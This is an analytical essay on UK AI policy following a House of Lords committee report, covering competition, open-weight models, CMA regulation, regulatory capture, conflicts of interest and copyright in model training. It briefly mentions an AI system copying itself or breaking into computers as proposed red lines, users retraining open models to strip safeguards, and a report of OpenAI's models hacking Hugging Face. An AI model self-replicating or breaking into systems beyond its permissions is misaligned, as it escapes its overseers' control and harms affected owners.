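Russell put near-term problems first. When Baroness Featherstone asked what the government should do, he said the first and easiest step was to ban AI systems from impersonating humans, so that people would always know when they were dealing with a machine. He also wanted a ban on certain deepfakes. He then turned to "red lines", kinds of behaviour that would disqualify a system during testing or trigger an immediate recall after release. His examples included a system copying itself, breaking into another computer and advising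 terrorists on biological weapons.

Some of these rules would address both present and future dangers. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is a problem today, and the same ability could be much more dangerous in a system that acted by itself. Russell also pointed out that software failures spread differently from ordinary accidents. A seagull flying into an aircraft engine doesn't lead other seagulls to do the same, but people who learn of a weakness in a model can exploit it everywhere. Regulators therefore have to plan for deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

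The committee and Russell differed mainly over who should have to prove that a model is safe. The committee, drawing largely on Russell's evidence, asked the Institute to find ways of "encouraging" developers to make systems safe by design. Russell wanted the state to set safety requirements and make developers prove they had met them, even if no existing model could pass. He warned against basing regulations on what developers could currently satisfy, which he thought "may be very little".

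## Market concentration and openly available models

Strict safety rules of the kind Russell wanted could give large companies an advantage, because a company with thousands of engineers can meet them more easily than a start-up can. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee worried about who would control LLMs and about what the models might do. It expected the businesses that dominated the market to have unprecedented power over access to information, but was unsure how competitive the market would be. Many leading developers had started outside the big technology firms but had since formed close ties with them. Microsoft backed OpenAI, for example, and Anthropic had relationships with Amazon and Google.

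### How a few firms could dominate

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers rent from a cloud company. The largest cloud companies also sell models, so a start-up may have to rent chips from a competitor. Access to data could also become an obstacle. Anyone can copy public web pages, but Epoch told the committee that developers would use up high-quality public text within three years, which would make private data and paid licences more valuable.

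A developer also has to reach customers. A firm that already owns a phone operating system or a word processor can offer its own assistant to users who would never look for another. Revenue and feedback from those users then help to fund and improve the next model.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) became more worried about market concentration after the committee reported. Its first review, in September 2023, had concluded that a healthy market would need both open and closed models at the frontier. In April 2024 the CMA warned that firms might restrict access to chips, data or talent, use their hold on existing markets to steer customers towards their own models, and use partnerships to strengthen their control over both these inputs and those markets. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading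 supplier of AI chips. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the regulator had started out curious and now had "real concerns". The CMA also accepted that such partnerships can help competition. A young company that can't otherwise pay for computing power may well need one.

Two witnesses gave the committee historical reasons to act early. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, known for its openly available image generators, said weak competition policy had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge computer scientist, recalled that open-source software had allowed the young Google to compete with Microsoft. He thought big technology companies now wanted closed systems so that no one could disrupt them in turn.

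The cost of training weakens Lawrence's comparison. Volunteers can write good software on ordinary computers, but training a leading model requires a very large budget. The open models of 2023 therefore depended heavily on companies such as Meta choosing to pay for them and give them away. A start-up that builds on such a model avoids the cost of training its own, but it still relies on a large firm to publish the next one.

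### Access against control

Open models are usually cheaper, and a business can adapt them and run them on its own machines. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said openness also made models more transparent and let a wider community improve them. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai described a "virtuous circle" in which more people experimented with the technology. The committee feared that a market of closed models would leave many businesses relying on a few suppliers, so one failure could affect all of them.

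The argument against openness is that nobody can undo a release. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot shut out a user who abuses it, as the developer of a closed model can, and anyone with a copy can train it to ignore its safeguards. Google DeepMind told the committee that the spread of capabilities after release was "irreversible". No central registry recorded the origin of published models, and research on hidden markers to trace them was at an early stage. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that many models would be hosted overseas, where British regulators would struggle to oversee them.

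The committee said that some open models took only six hours and a few hundred dollars to train, citing a description of Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers made by further training Meta's LLaMA. The figure covers only that further training. Meta had already paid for the expensive part, which was training LLaMA itself. The figure is therefore good evidence that misuse is cheap once a capable model is public, but not that small firms could compete at the frontier.

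The committee noted that closed models can also leak, since hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might release their weights. It decided that banning highly capable open models would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. Instead it asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, set common expectations for documentation, and review which types of model would be safe to publish.

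The committee wanted new rules to avoid stifling "low-risk" open models but did not say how to identify them. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, said the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if it could freeze them as they were, but that he was concerned about the next generation. That dividing line is rough, and it moves with each new generation. The competition policy therefore depended on a safety assessment that the Institute had yet to make.

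The committee's framing also made openness and competition look more alike than they are. Closed developers can compete fiercely on price and quality, and a dominant firm can release a model openly to weaken its rivals. Open models help customers switch and small firms build products, but anyone who wants to train a successor still needs the chips to do it.

### Who stood to gain

The committee recognised that witnesses' interests had shaped their arguments. The table sets out some of these interests.

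| Witness | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Make open innovation and competition an explicit aim of policy | Published open models |
| Hugging Face | Openness brings transparency and shared improvements | Hosts open models |
| Mozilla.ai | Openness lets more people experiment | Worked on open AI |
| Microsoft | Supports openness in general, but powerful open models need more guardrails | Backed OpenAI and sold access to its closed models |
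| Google and Google DeepMind | Much the same as Microsoft | Sold closed models of their own |
| Getty Images | Rules should not exempt open models | Was suing Stability AI over copyright |
| Neil Lawrence | Large firms want closed systems to avoid disruption | Held a professorship named after DeepMind |

Almost every company recommended rules that would suit its own business, but that doesn't make the recommendations wrong. Google DeepMind had a commercial reason to say that nobody can recall an open model, but the claim is true. Lawrence's evidence deserves a little extra weight because it went against DeepMind, the company his professorship is named after. A company's principles can also change with its plans. Meta had been the best-known large company supporting openness, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it published.

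The committee handled one of these requests well, keeping the part that would help consumers and dropping the part that would most directly have helped Stability AI. Brooks had asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee's recommendation used much the same words, but left out "open innovation" and added that the government should not back open models over closed ones, or the reverse.

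### The recommendation and the government's reply

The committee asked ministers to make market competition an explicit policy objective and to work with the CMA to keep the market for foundation models under close review. It argued that Britain would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed technology because of its "particular strengths in mid-tier businesses". But by the committee's own figures, only 8 per cent of the UK's roughly 3,170 AI companies were medium-sized, while 60 per cent were micro businesses and 28 per cent were small. The total includes British offices of American firms and companies that merely use AI in their products. Still, if most British AI companies are very small, the case for protecting cheap, adaptable models is stronger than the committee suggested.

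In her April 2024 reply, Donelan agreed that open-source AI would play an important role in competition and innovation. She said that any rules for highly capable models would be designed to limit harm to useful open-source work, and that a bill then before Parliament would give the CMA the tools it needed. She neither adopted nor rejected the explicit objective.

Stowell (2024) wrote back on 2 May. She welcomed the assurances about open source but saw a trend towards consolidation among the most advanced developers, and repeated the request. She explained that an explicit objective would require officials to consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed a policy or technical standard, and that people inside and outside government would examine their reasoning. A spokesperson for DSIT answered that its existing approach would encourage "an open, competitive market in AI", according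 to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs* (2024).

Two weeks later Donelan (2024) said that competition in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. That plan dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, and covered digital regulation in general. Competition was not among the five principles in the AI White Paper, the most natural place for an explicit AI objective. Donelan also said that before legislating on AI the government would consider whether new measures would unduly dampen competition. This went some way towards what Stowell wanted, but it applied only to legislation and included no outside scrutiny, so her complaint was fair.

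### Partnerships under merger law

The CMA first used its existing merger powers. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it ruled on five deals between large technology firms and AI developers, and blocked none. It decided that Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under merger law. Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another developer, did qualify, but the CMA cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

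The CMA took longest to decide on Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not later acquired control, so there was no new merger to review. Four of the five decisions were therefore about whether the law applied, and did not establish that the partnerships were harmless. In July 2024 the CMA had joined the European Commission and the two American competition authorities in warning about concentrated control of AI's essential inputs (JD Supra, *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models*, 2024). Merger law is poorly suited to this concern because a supplier can have great power over a customer without owning any of it.

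### New powers and an instruction to support growth

Donelan had cited the bill that became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since January 2025, the Act has also allowed the CMA to give a very large firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The CMA must first show that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. It can then impose rules on how the firm behaves, though designation itself has no immediate effect and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

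As these powers took effect, the new Labour government was pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, initially on an interim basis. In May they used a non-binding "strategic steer" to tell the CMA to support growth and investment and to use its digital powers proportionately. Growth and competition, which the committee had wanted as an aim of AI policy, can support each other, since new firms often bring growth. They conflict when a large company offers to build data centres in Britain but wants to avoid an investigation.

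The CMA's treatment of cloud computing is consistent with the steer, though the steer may not have caused it. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud services, and recommended that the regulator prioritise investigating both for designation. In 2026 the CMA instead welcomed steps by the two companies on fees for moving data out and on making their services work with others. By October it thought they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

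The CMA has been firmer about distribution. On 10 October 2025 it designated Google in general search, after finding that the company handled more than 90 per cent of British searches (CMA, 2025). The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer searches with generated text, but currently excludes Google's Gemini assistant. This boundary may be hard to maintain because people can put the same question to the search features or to Gemini. In June 2026 the regulator imposed rules on fair ranking, data portability and publishers' control over AI features. In September it proposed that people using Android phones or the Chrome browser should choose a search service at first use and receive a reminder every year, with qualifying AI assistants among the options (CMA, 2026). It expected to decide by the end of the year.

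The CMA may designate Microsoft next. It suggested office software as a priority for its new powers in April 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*, but opened its investigation only in May 2026. In October it proposed to designate Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Word and the Copilot assistant. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA is concerned that customers find it too hard to switch. It is also examining bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals, according to Ingham (2026) in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), just over three years after the committee published its report.

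These cases could stop firms from using old monopolies to win the market for AI assistants. They do little about the cost of training a model or the supply of chips, and no designation so far covers the development of foundation models.

### How concentrated the market is

In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give 2,770, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Menlo invests in Anthropic and surveyed only American companies, so its figures are rough. But even if Anthropic's share were ten points lower, the total would still exceed 2,000.

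The same estimates put OpenAI's share at 50 per cent in 2023. OpenAI lost its lead in this part of the market within two years, although the committee had heard fears that the first big developers would entrench theirs. The company that overtook it relied on Amazon and Google for money and computing power. Developers can therefore compete with each other while still depending on a small number of suppliers.

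Open models had become much better, but not more popular with businesses. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had put the gap at about a year. Menlo found that open models' share of business use fell from 19 to 11 per cent over roughly the same period. Businesses evidently look for more than high test scores, and the committee had expected trust to affect how widely people used open models. Trust may matter more now that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

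The three-month estimate compares publicly released models. When a company offers its best model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, open models are further behind the frontier than the estimate suggests.

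## Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve a market's dominant firms instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industry groups, because they have more resources than the general public and more interest in influencing the law. AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

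The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It thought capture might result from lobbying, officials' dependence on a narrow pool of private expertise, or groupthink. This could lead to rules that favoured a few companies, for example by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

### Lobbying, expertise and groupthink

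On lobbying, the committee noted that developers were forming groups to represent them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which favoured "open science". The committee also cited press reports that big technology companies were paying the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy. None of this shows undue influence over British officials. The rivalry between the two groups may protect the public if officials listen to both.

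The evidence on expertise was stronger, and much of it came from inside government. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript of 12 September 2023, Ian Hogarth said that when he arrived at DSIT to lead the taskforce, it had one researcher with a machine learning background, who had left a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later, he said, he had ten people with real expertise and was competing with companies that offered ten times the pay. He wanted the government to test models itself so that companies were no longer "marking their own homework". Recruiting from industry could therefore make officials less dependent on what companies told them, but it could also bring the industry's views into government.

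Neil Lawrence disputed part of this at the same hearing. He had worked with government for seven years and felt "a little annoyed" by talk of missing expertise because it overlooked the Alan Turing Institute and publicly funded research. If he was right, the pool of experts was narrow partly because ministers had chosen to look for them in only one place.

The committee used "groupthink" to mean a dominant view that nobody systematically challenges, and cited Parliament's work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War. Baroness Harding had noticed that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that it included a practising GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard, and that he would announce more members. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on regulating language models, also describes a cultural side to capture, which includes intellectual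 and ideological dominance. This is the hardest kind to prove, because it leaves no record of meetings or donations and the officials concerned may sincerely believe they reached their views by themselves.

### Did the committee find capture or only the conditions for it?

Many of those who warned the committee about capture had something to gain by doing so. Andreessen Horowitz, which feared that large AI businesses would become a "government-protected cartel", invests in AI start-ups that strict rules could easily make less valuable. OpenUK represents the open technology industry. The Open Markets Institute has no product to sell, but it campaigns against monopolies, so the warning supports its cause. The committee also cites a Bloomberg article whose headline reports that the head of Google DeepMind dismissed Meta's criticisms as "preposterous".

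Lawrence was the main academic voice. The committee quoted his warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" but left out the rest of the sentence. According to the transcript, he added that there were also serious and important points about security and bad actors getting hold of the models.

Leading developers had asked for rules that might suit them, though they may still have been right to propose them. In the best-known case, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. Licensing could protect OpenAI from competitors, but Altman also wanted lighter treatment for small developers. Such requests do not show that developers got the rules they wanted.

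The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set out a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book he edited with David Moss. Anyone alleging capture should say what policy would serve the public, show that actual policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the shift.

The committee's evidence does not pass this test, and the committee did not claim it did. Government policy did shift towards safety in 2023, but people disagreed about whether the shift harmed the public, and no witness showed that a company had caused it. The shift also had not produced a binding rule that could keep a competitor out of the market, since the White Paper left AI to existing regulators and developers shared their models voluntarily.

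The committee showed that the conditions for regulatory capture existed. Expertise was scarce, officials needed the industry's help, and DSIT had no special procedures for challenging the advice it received. This evidence justified recommending safeguards, which are most useful before capture happens, but it did not establish that ministers had become interested in safety because companies lobbied them.

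### Ian Hogarth's investments

The committee's main example was Hogarth. He and his investment firm had put money into businesses in the field the taskforce would cover. When DSIT announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to several measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for such models.

Stowell raised the matter at the September hearing. Hogarth said that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), had gone through every investment he had made. The job was unpaid, and giving up valuable shares to do it had been "reasonably expensive". He thought there was a reason to delay publishing details until the sales were complete, but he welcomed scrutiny. Stowell told him that publication would protect him as much as anybody else.

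Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September. Munby replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that she could not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She described the process in general terms, named no company and offered a meeting. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so the work was apparently unfinished four months after Hogarth took the job. The committee discussed the case with Munby in private, and Stowell wrote again on 30 November.

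The committee said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. It praised his commitment to public service and was reassured that officials took such conflicts of interest seriously. But it complained that the public could not check how the conflicts were being handled, because DSIT had said too little about the measures to address them and had set no deadline for confirming that the measures were complete.

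DSIT first published details of Ian Hogarth's outside interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment and after a change of government. The February 2025 update of *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) names five companies.

| Company | Business | What Hogarth did with his stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Divested |
| Conjecture | AI safety | Divested |
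| Lakera | Security for systems built on LLMs | Divested |
| Stability AI | Open models | Arranged to make no personal gain |
| Faculty | AI consultancy | Divested, although it was outside the taskforce's scope |

The agreement's best safeguard was that Hogarth sold his shares at their June 2023 value, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair, including the taskforce's own actions. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information. He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural, but stepped aside from the firm's decisions about companies directly within the Institute's scope.

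The list makes it harder to argue that his investments would have biased him in one direction. Anthropic might gain from rules that restricted open models, whereas Stability AI would lose. But Conjecture and Lakera could both benefit from greater official concern about safety, which the committee thought had gone too far.

DSIT could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the pricing rule in 2023, without revealing anything about the buyers. The secrecy also affected the inquiry. Ben Brooks of Stability AI gave evidence alongside Hogarth on 12 September and told members that his company "particularly" welcomed Hogarth's appointment. DSIT had not publicly disclosed that Hogarth had invested in Stability AI.

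Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October 2024, presumably about the declaration, which had come out eleven days earlier. UK Parliament lists no reply.

### The proposed safeguards and the government's answer

The committee wanted DSIT and the regulators to tighten their procedures for making policy, dealing with industry and commissioning outside advice. Its suggestions were:

- metrics for how new policies and standards affect competition
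- "red teaming", in which people take an opponent's point of view and look for faults in a plan, as the Ministry of Defence does
- more technical training for officials
- public consultation on proposed technical standards and benchmarks

The committee also wanted the government to describe the types of measure it was taking to address conflicts of interest in high-profile AI posts, and to confirm publicly within six months of each appointment that those measures were complete. Had that deadline applied to Hogarth's appointment, DSIT would have missed it by ten months.

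Red teaming helps only if the challengers come from outside the group whose advice they are testing. Consultation gives campaigners and small firms a chance to comment, but large companies have the most staff to write responses, so it could increase their influence. A competition metric would detect rules that shut out newcomers but miss capture that leaves the public unprotected, since a government that abolished every safety rule might score well on it. The six-month statement is the most modest proposal and the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see whether it has been published.

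Viscount Camrose had shown little interest in such procedures. When the committee asked him in November 2023 what DSIT was doing about capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies and did not suggest stronger governance. Donelan's later promise to consider the effect on competition before legislating resembled the first suggestion but did not include a published measure.

The declaration about Hogarth eventually gave the committee most of what it had wanted, but the government still relies on private agreements with senior officials. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, a minister said that the managing partner of the fund, which invests public money in AI, steps aside from decisions that might involve a conflict. DSIT's permanent secretary had discussed these arrangements "in detail" and agreed to them. Munby had given Stowell much the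 same assurance in 2023.

### Capture through weaker rules

Andreessen Horowitz feared rules so strict that only large companies could comply. An industry can also capture policy by weakening rules or preventing them. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande examined both possibilities in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how.

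The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence on academics, and nine its management of information. Seven pointed to the media, and seven to policymakers' deference to high-status companies.

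The interviews record what informed people believed, not how often companies succeeded. Seventeen people are too few to estimate that, and British politics may work differently. But the study is a good reason to doubt that fear of capture always favours lighter rules. It doesn't fully vindicate the committee's opponents, because a policy that overemphasised safety would fit the experts' third worry. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, stricter ethics and transparency requirements, and better access for civil society. The committee's list includes nothing like the independent research funding, which would address the industry's influence on the academics officials consult.

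The same company can lobby for both stricter and looser regulation. OpenAI, whose chief executive supported licensing in Washington, also sent European officials a white paper arguing for a narrow interpretation of which general-purpose systems counted as high-risk. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* cites this as an example of industry influence that can lead to regulatory capture.

Asking for more evidence can have the same effect as asking for weaker rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy that has held back regulation in other fields until long after it was needed. It also reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The article's argument may be sound, but its readers needed to know about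 these ties, just as the public needed to know about Hogarth's shares.

Britain did not go on to impose strict rules on LLM developers, so capture through weak rules is harder to rule out there than the kind Andreessen Horowitz described. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments from developers were enough. Her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

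The lack of binding rules has other possible explanations. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Pressure from Washington is another. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on a technology agreement with the United States had restarted but remained stuck over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. American companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the original deal. If ministers relaxed the rules to secure such an agreement, technology companies would benefit as much as if they had persuaded British officials themselves, and none of the committee's safeguards would detect it.

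### Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The government has formed closer ties with the leading developers since the report. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that DSIT signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 on opportunities for using AI. A memorandum with OpenAI followed in July and covered public services, infrastructure and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. That month, ministers also announced that Google Cloud would help modernise government systems and train up to 100,000 civil servants. In December they agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind on science and security. The campaign group Foxglove criticised the OpenAI memorandum as vague and warned that public data would be very valuable to the company.

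In October 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a new £100 million government laboratory that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to Koopman (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the laboratory would help Britain lead the world in AI safety and security. The credits probably cost the developers much less than their face value, and researchers who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch. The credits are still a useful gift, because researchers cannot study what the leading models do in biology without access to them.

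Critics raised a similar objection that month to Nvidia's plan to put $250 million into British AI safety research. *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reported their warning that the plan could deepen the country's dependence on American technology.

Ministers present close relationships with AI developers as a way of making people safer. On 3 December 2026 Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told an MP that the AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before their release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The argument for close relationships is good as long as testing depends on the companies' cooperation. But that dependence also gives the Institute a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it examines, which is a condition for capture even if the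 Institute has conducted all its tests honestly so far.

### From government to Anthropic

Hogarth had come into government from industry. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who set up the taskforce, moved in the other direction and became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The committee that advised on former ministers' jobs noted that Anthropic was a "stakeholder of the UK government", and told him not to lobby the government for the company until two years after he left office.

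Matt Clifford's case caused more trouble. He had drawn up the government's AI strategy and, since 2022, had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. In September 2026 he took what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his post at ARIA. ARIA also had a commercial licence for Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had no involvement in those dealings, which ARIA's executives handled separately with outside lawyers. The department responsible for ARIA had approved the arrangement.

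Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers whether any conflict was too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, five days after the press reported his new job. He said he did not want it to distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). On the same day, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the department in his letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) to publish its assessment of the conflict and the measures it had agreed.

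Hogarth's agreement was stronger than Clifford's because he gave up potential profit from companies within the taskforce's scope. Clifford would have kept a job with a company whose business overlapped with much of ARIA's work. Stepping aside from decisions about Anthropic would not have covered ARIA's choices about its competitors or about AI research in general. The Lords committee's six-month rule would not have helped, since it applied to people entering public roles and Clifford's conflict arose when he took a private one. To cover his case, a rule would have to require publication before the new job began.

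## Copyright and the training of models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought ministers were already helping technology companies on copyright by doing nothing while developers trained models on other people's books, articles, pictures and music, whereas it saw regulatory capture mostly as a future risk. The committee, several of whose members had ties to the arts or the press, said its concerns about copyright were "even deeper" than those about market power. Almost three years later, neither Parliament nor any British court has decided whether training a model on copyright works without a licence is illegal.

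### Where the copying happens

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in the work. A journalist can therefore report the facts from a rival's article in different words. Section 16 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lists the acts that a copyright owner controls, which include copying the work and making it available online. Under section 17, copying includes storing a work electronically in any medium, even briefly. Section 16 does not list reading or learning, so a developer's legal position depends on whether it copies works to train a model and in which country it does so.

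The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how these copies arise. A developer starts with a dataset that may contain billions of items. Some datasets contain the works themselves. Common Crawl, for example, hosts copies of web pages it has collected, and The Pile, which combined several collections of text, included a set of pirated books called Books3. The LAION datasets instead contain captions and links to images, so each developer has to download the images itself.

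The developer then downloads the data, which creates local copies, and prepares it for training. Software removes duplicates and poor-quality material, and splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as numbers. Software often also compresses pictures into their main features. Training adjusts the model's weights according to its errors in predicting the next word or a missing one, and fine-tuning repeats the process with a smaller, more specialised collection. A finished product can also copy works while people use it, for instance when a search assistant fetches news articles to summarise them.

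According to the UK Government, anyone who downloads copyright works in the UK to train a model infringes copyright unless they have a licence or an exception applies. It is harder to tell whether compressed data counts as a copy. The government gives the example of a drawing of a cartoon mouse. Nobody owns the ears, whiskers and tail that most cartoon mice have. The artist's creativity lies in how they shape and combine those features. A compressed file that keeps those creative choices is still a copy, whatever its size, but people disagree about whether the files that developers use for training keep them.

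### What the 1988 Act allows

Section 28A, one of the two exceptions that matter most, allows temporary copies, such as those a computer makes when someone views a web page. The copy must be transient or incidental, and an essential part of a technological process. Its only purpose must be to send a work across a network or to enable a lawful use, and it must have no economic significance of its own. A few brief copies made during training might qualify, but a dataset that a company stores for months and uses for several models almost certainly would not.

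Section 29A allows text and data mining, which means using computers to analyse large bodies of material, but only for non-commercial research and only by people who already have lawful access to the works. They may not pass the copies to someone else or use them for another purpose, so a company cannot ask a university to make the copies and then take them over. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright, proposed extending this exception to commercial mining. The committee criticised the plan in its earlier report on the creative industries, and ministers dropped it in 2023.

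Britain has no equivalent of "fair use", the flexible defence that many American developers rely on. American judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. How fair use will apply to AI is still uncertain. The UK Government counted more than 70 copyright cases about AI in American courts, most of them involving fair use.

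### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

Even if a developer broke the law by copying works during training, the finished model may not contain them. The committee explained that developers convert text into tokens and that the final model contains only statistical representations of the training data. The argument that the model contains no copies depends on the statistical representations, because software can usually turn tokens back into the original text word for word. Each work changes the weights only slightly, and the model keeps patterns that many works have in common. Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German developer Aleph Alpha, told the committee that it was technically impossible to trace a particular word or sentence back to even a handful of sources.

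A model may memorise material that appears many times in its training data. Removing identical files does not always prevent this, since a famous character can appear in thousands of different pictures. The UK Government cited a case in which a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. The Publishers Association told the government's consultation about a model that reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word.

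Whether a model contains copies is therefore partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ between models and between works. The weights are much more likely to contain text from a best-selling novel, which people quote all over the internet, than from an obscure one. Writers of obscure books may find it harder to prove that a model contains their work, even though the developer copied it in the same way.

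### The case for and against developers

Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the committee that developers were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" in how they collected, stored and handled text. He said outputs showed that some had used Books3. The Financial Times said developers could have obtained its articles legally but had chosen not to. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, feared that AI tools built on its journalism could make independent, commercially funded news impossible.

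Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University, gave the clearest legal argument for rightsholders. She said that the 1988 Act covered storing works electronically, and that the exception for temporary copies was narrow and did not apply to LLMs. She also rejected the comparison between a model and a person reading a book, because developers had a commercial purpose. This second argument is stronger as a claim about what the law should be than about what it is. A person who copies a whole novel for pleasure can also infringe copyright, and a commercial purpose matters mainly when someone relies on an exception.

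Developers made several arguments, not all about British law. Microsoft came closest to answering Bosher. It said that copyright did not extend to ideas, that everyone should be able to read and learn from works, and that mining public, lawfully accessed works should not need a licence. But section 29A would be largely unnecessary if mining never needed permission. Stability AI said that fair use protected its activities in countries such as the United States, but that does not show they would be lawful in Britain. OpenAI said that copyright law "does not forbid training", which is literally true but does not address the copying that training requires.

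OpenAI also said it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Meta, Stability AI and Microsoft warned that limited data would produce worse or more biased models. These may be good reasons for Parliament to change the law, but they do not show that the use was already legal, and rightsholders could reply that material so essential must be worth paying for. Richard Mollet of RELX, which owns publications and builds software with them, said the company managed to innovate while respecting copyright. But RELX owns much of the material it needs, so its experience may be of little help to a start-up.

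Viscount Camrose, whose job also covered intellectual property, would not say which side was right, because he thought the answer depended on context. He also said that anyone who intended to infringe copyright could quite easily train their model in another country.

### The committee's judgement and its five remedies

The committee did not decide whether training models on copyrighted work was legal. It said the law was complex but its principles were clear: copyright exists to reward creators, stop others using their work without permission and encourage innovation. It thought it unfair for technology firms to use rightsholders' data commercially without permission or payment and make vast sums from it. It concluded that the law was failing and that the government had a duty to act.

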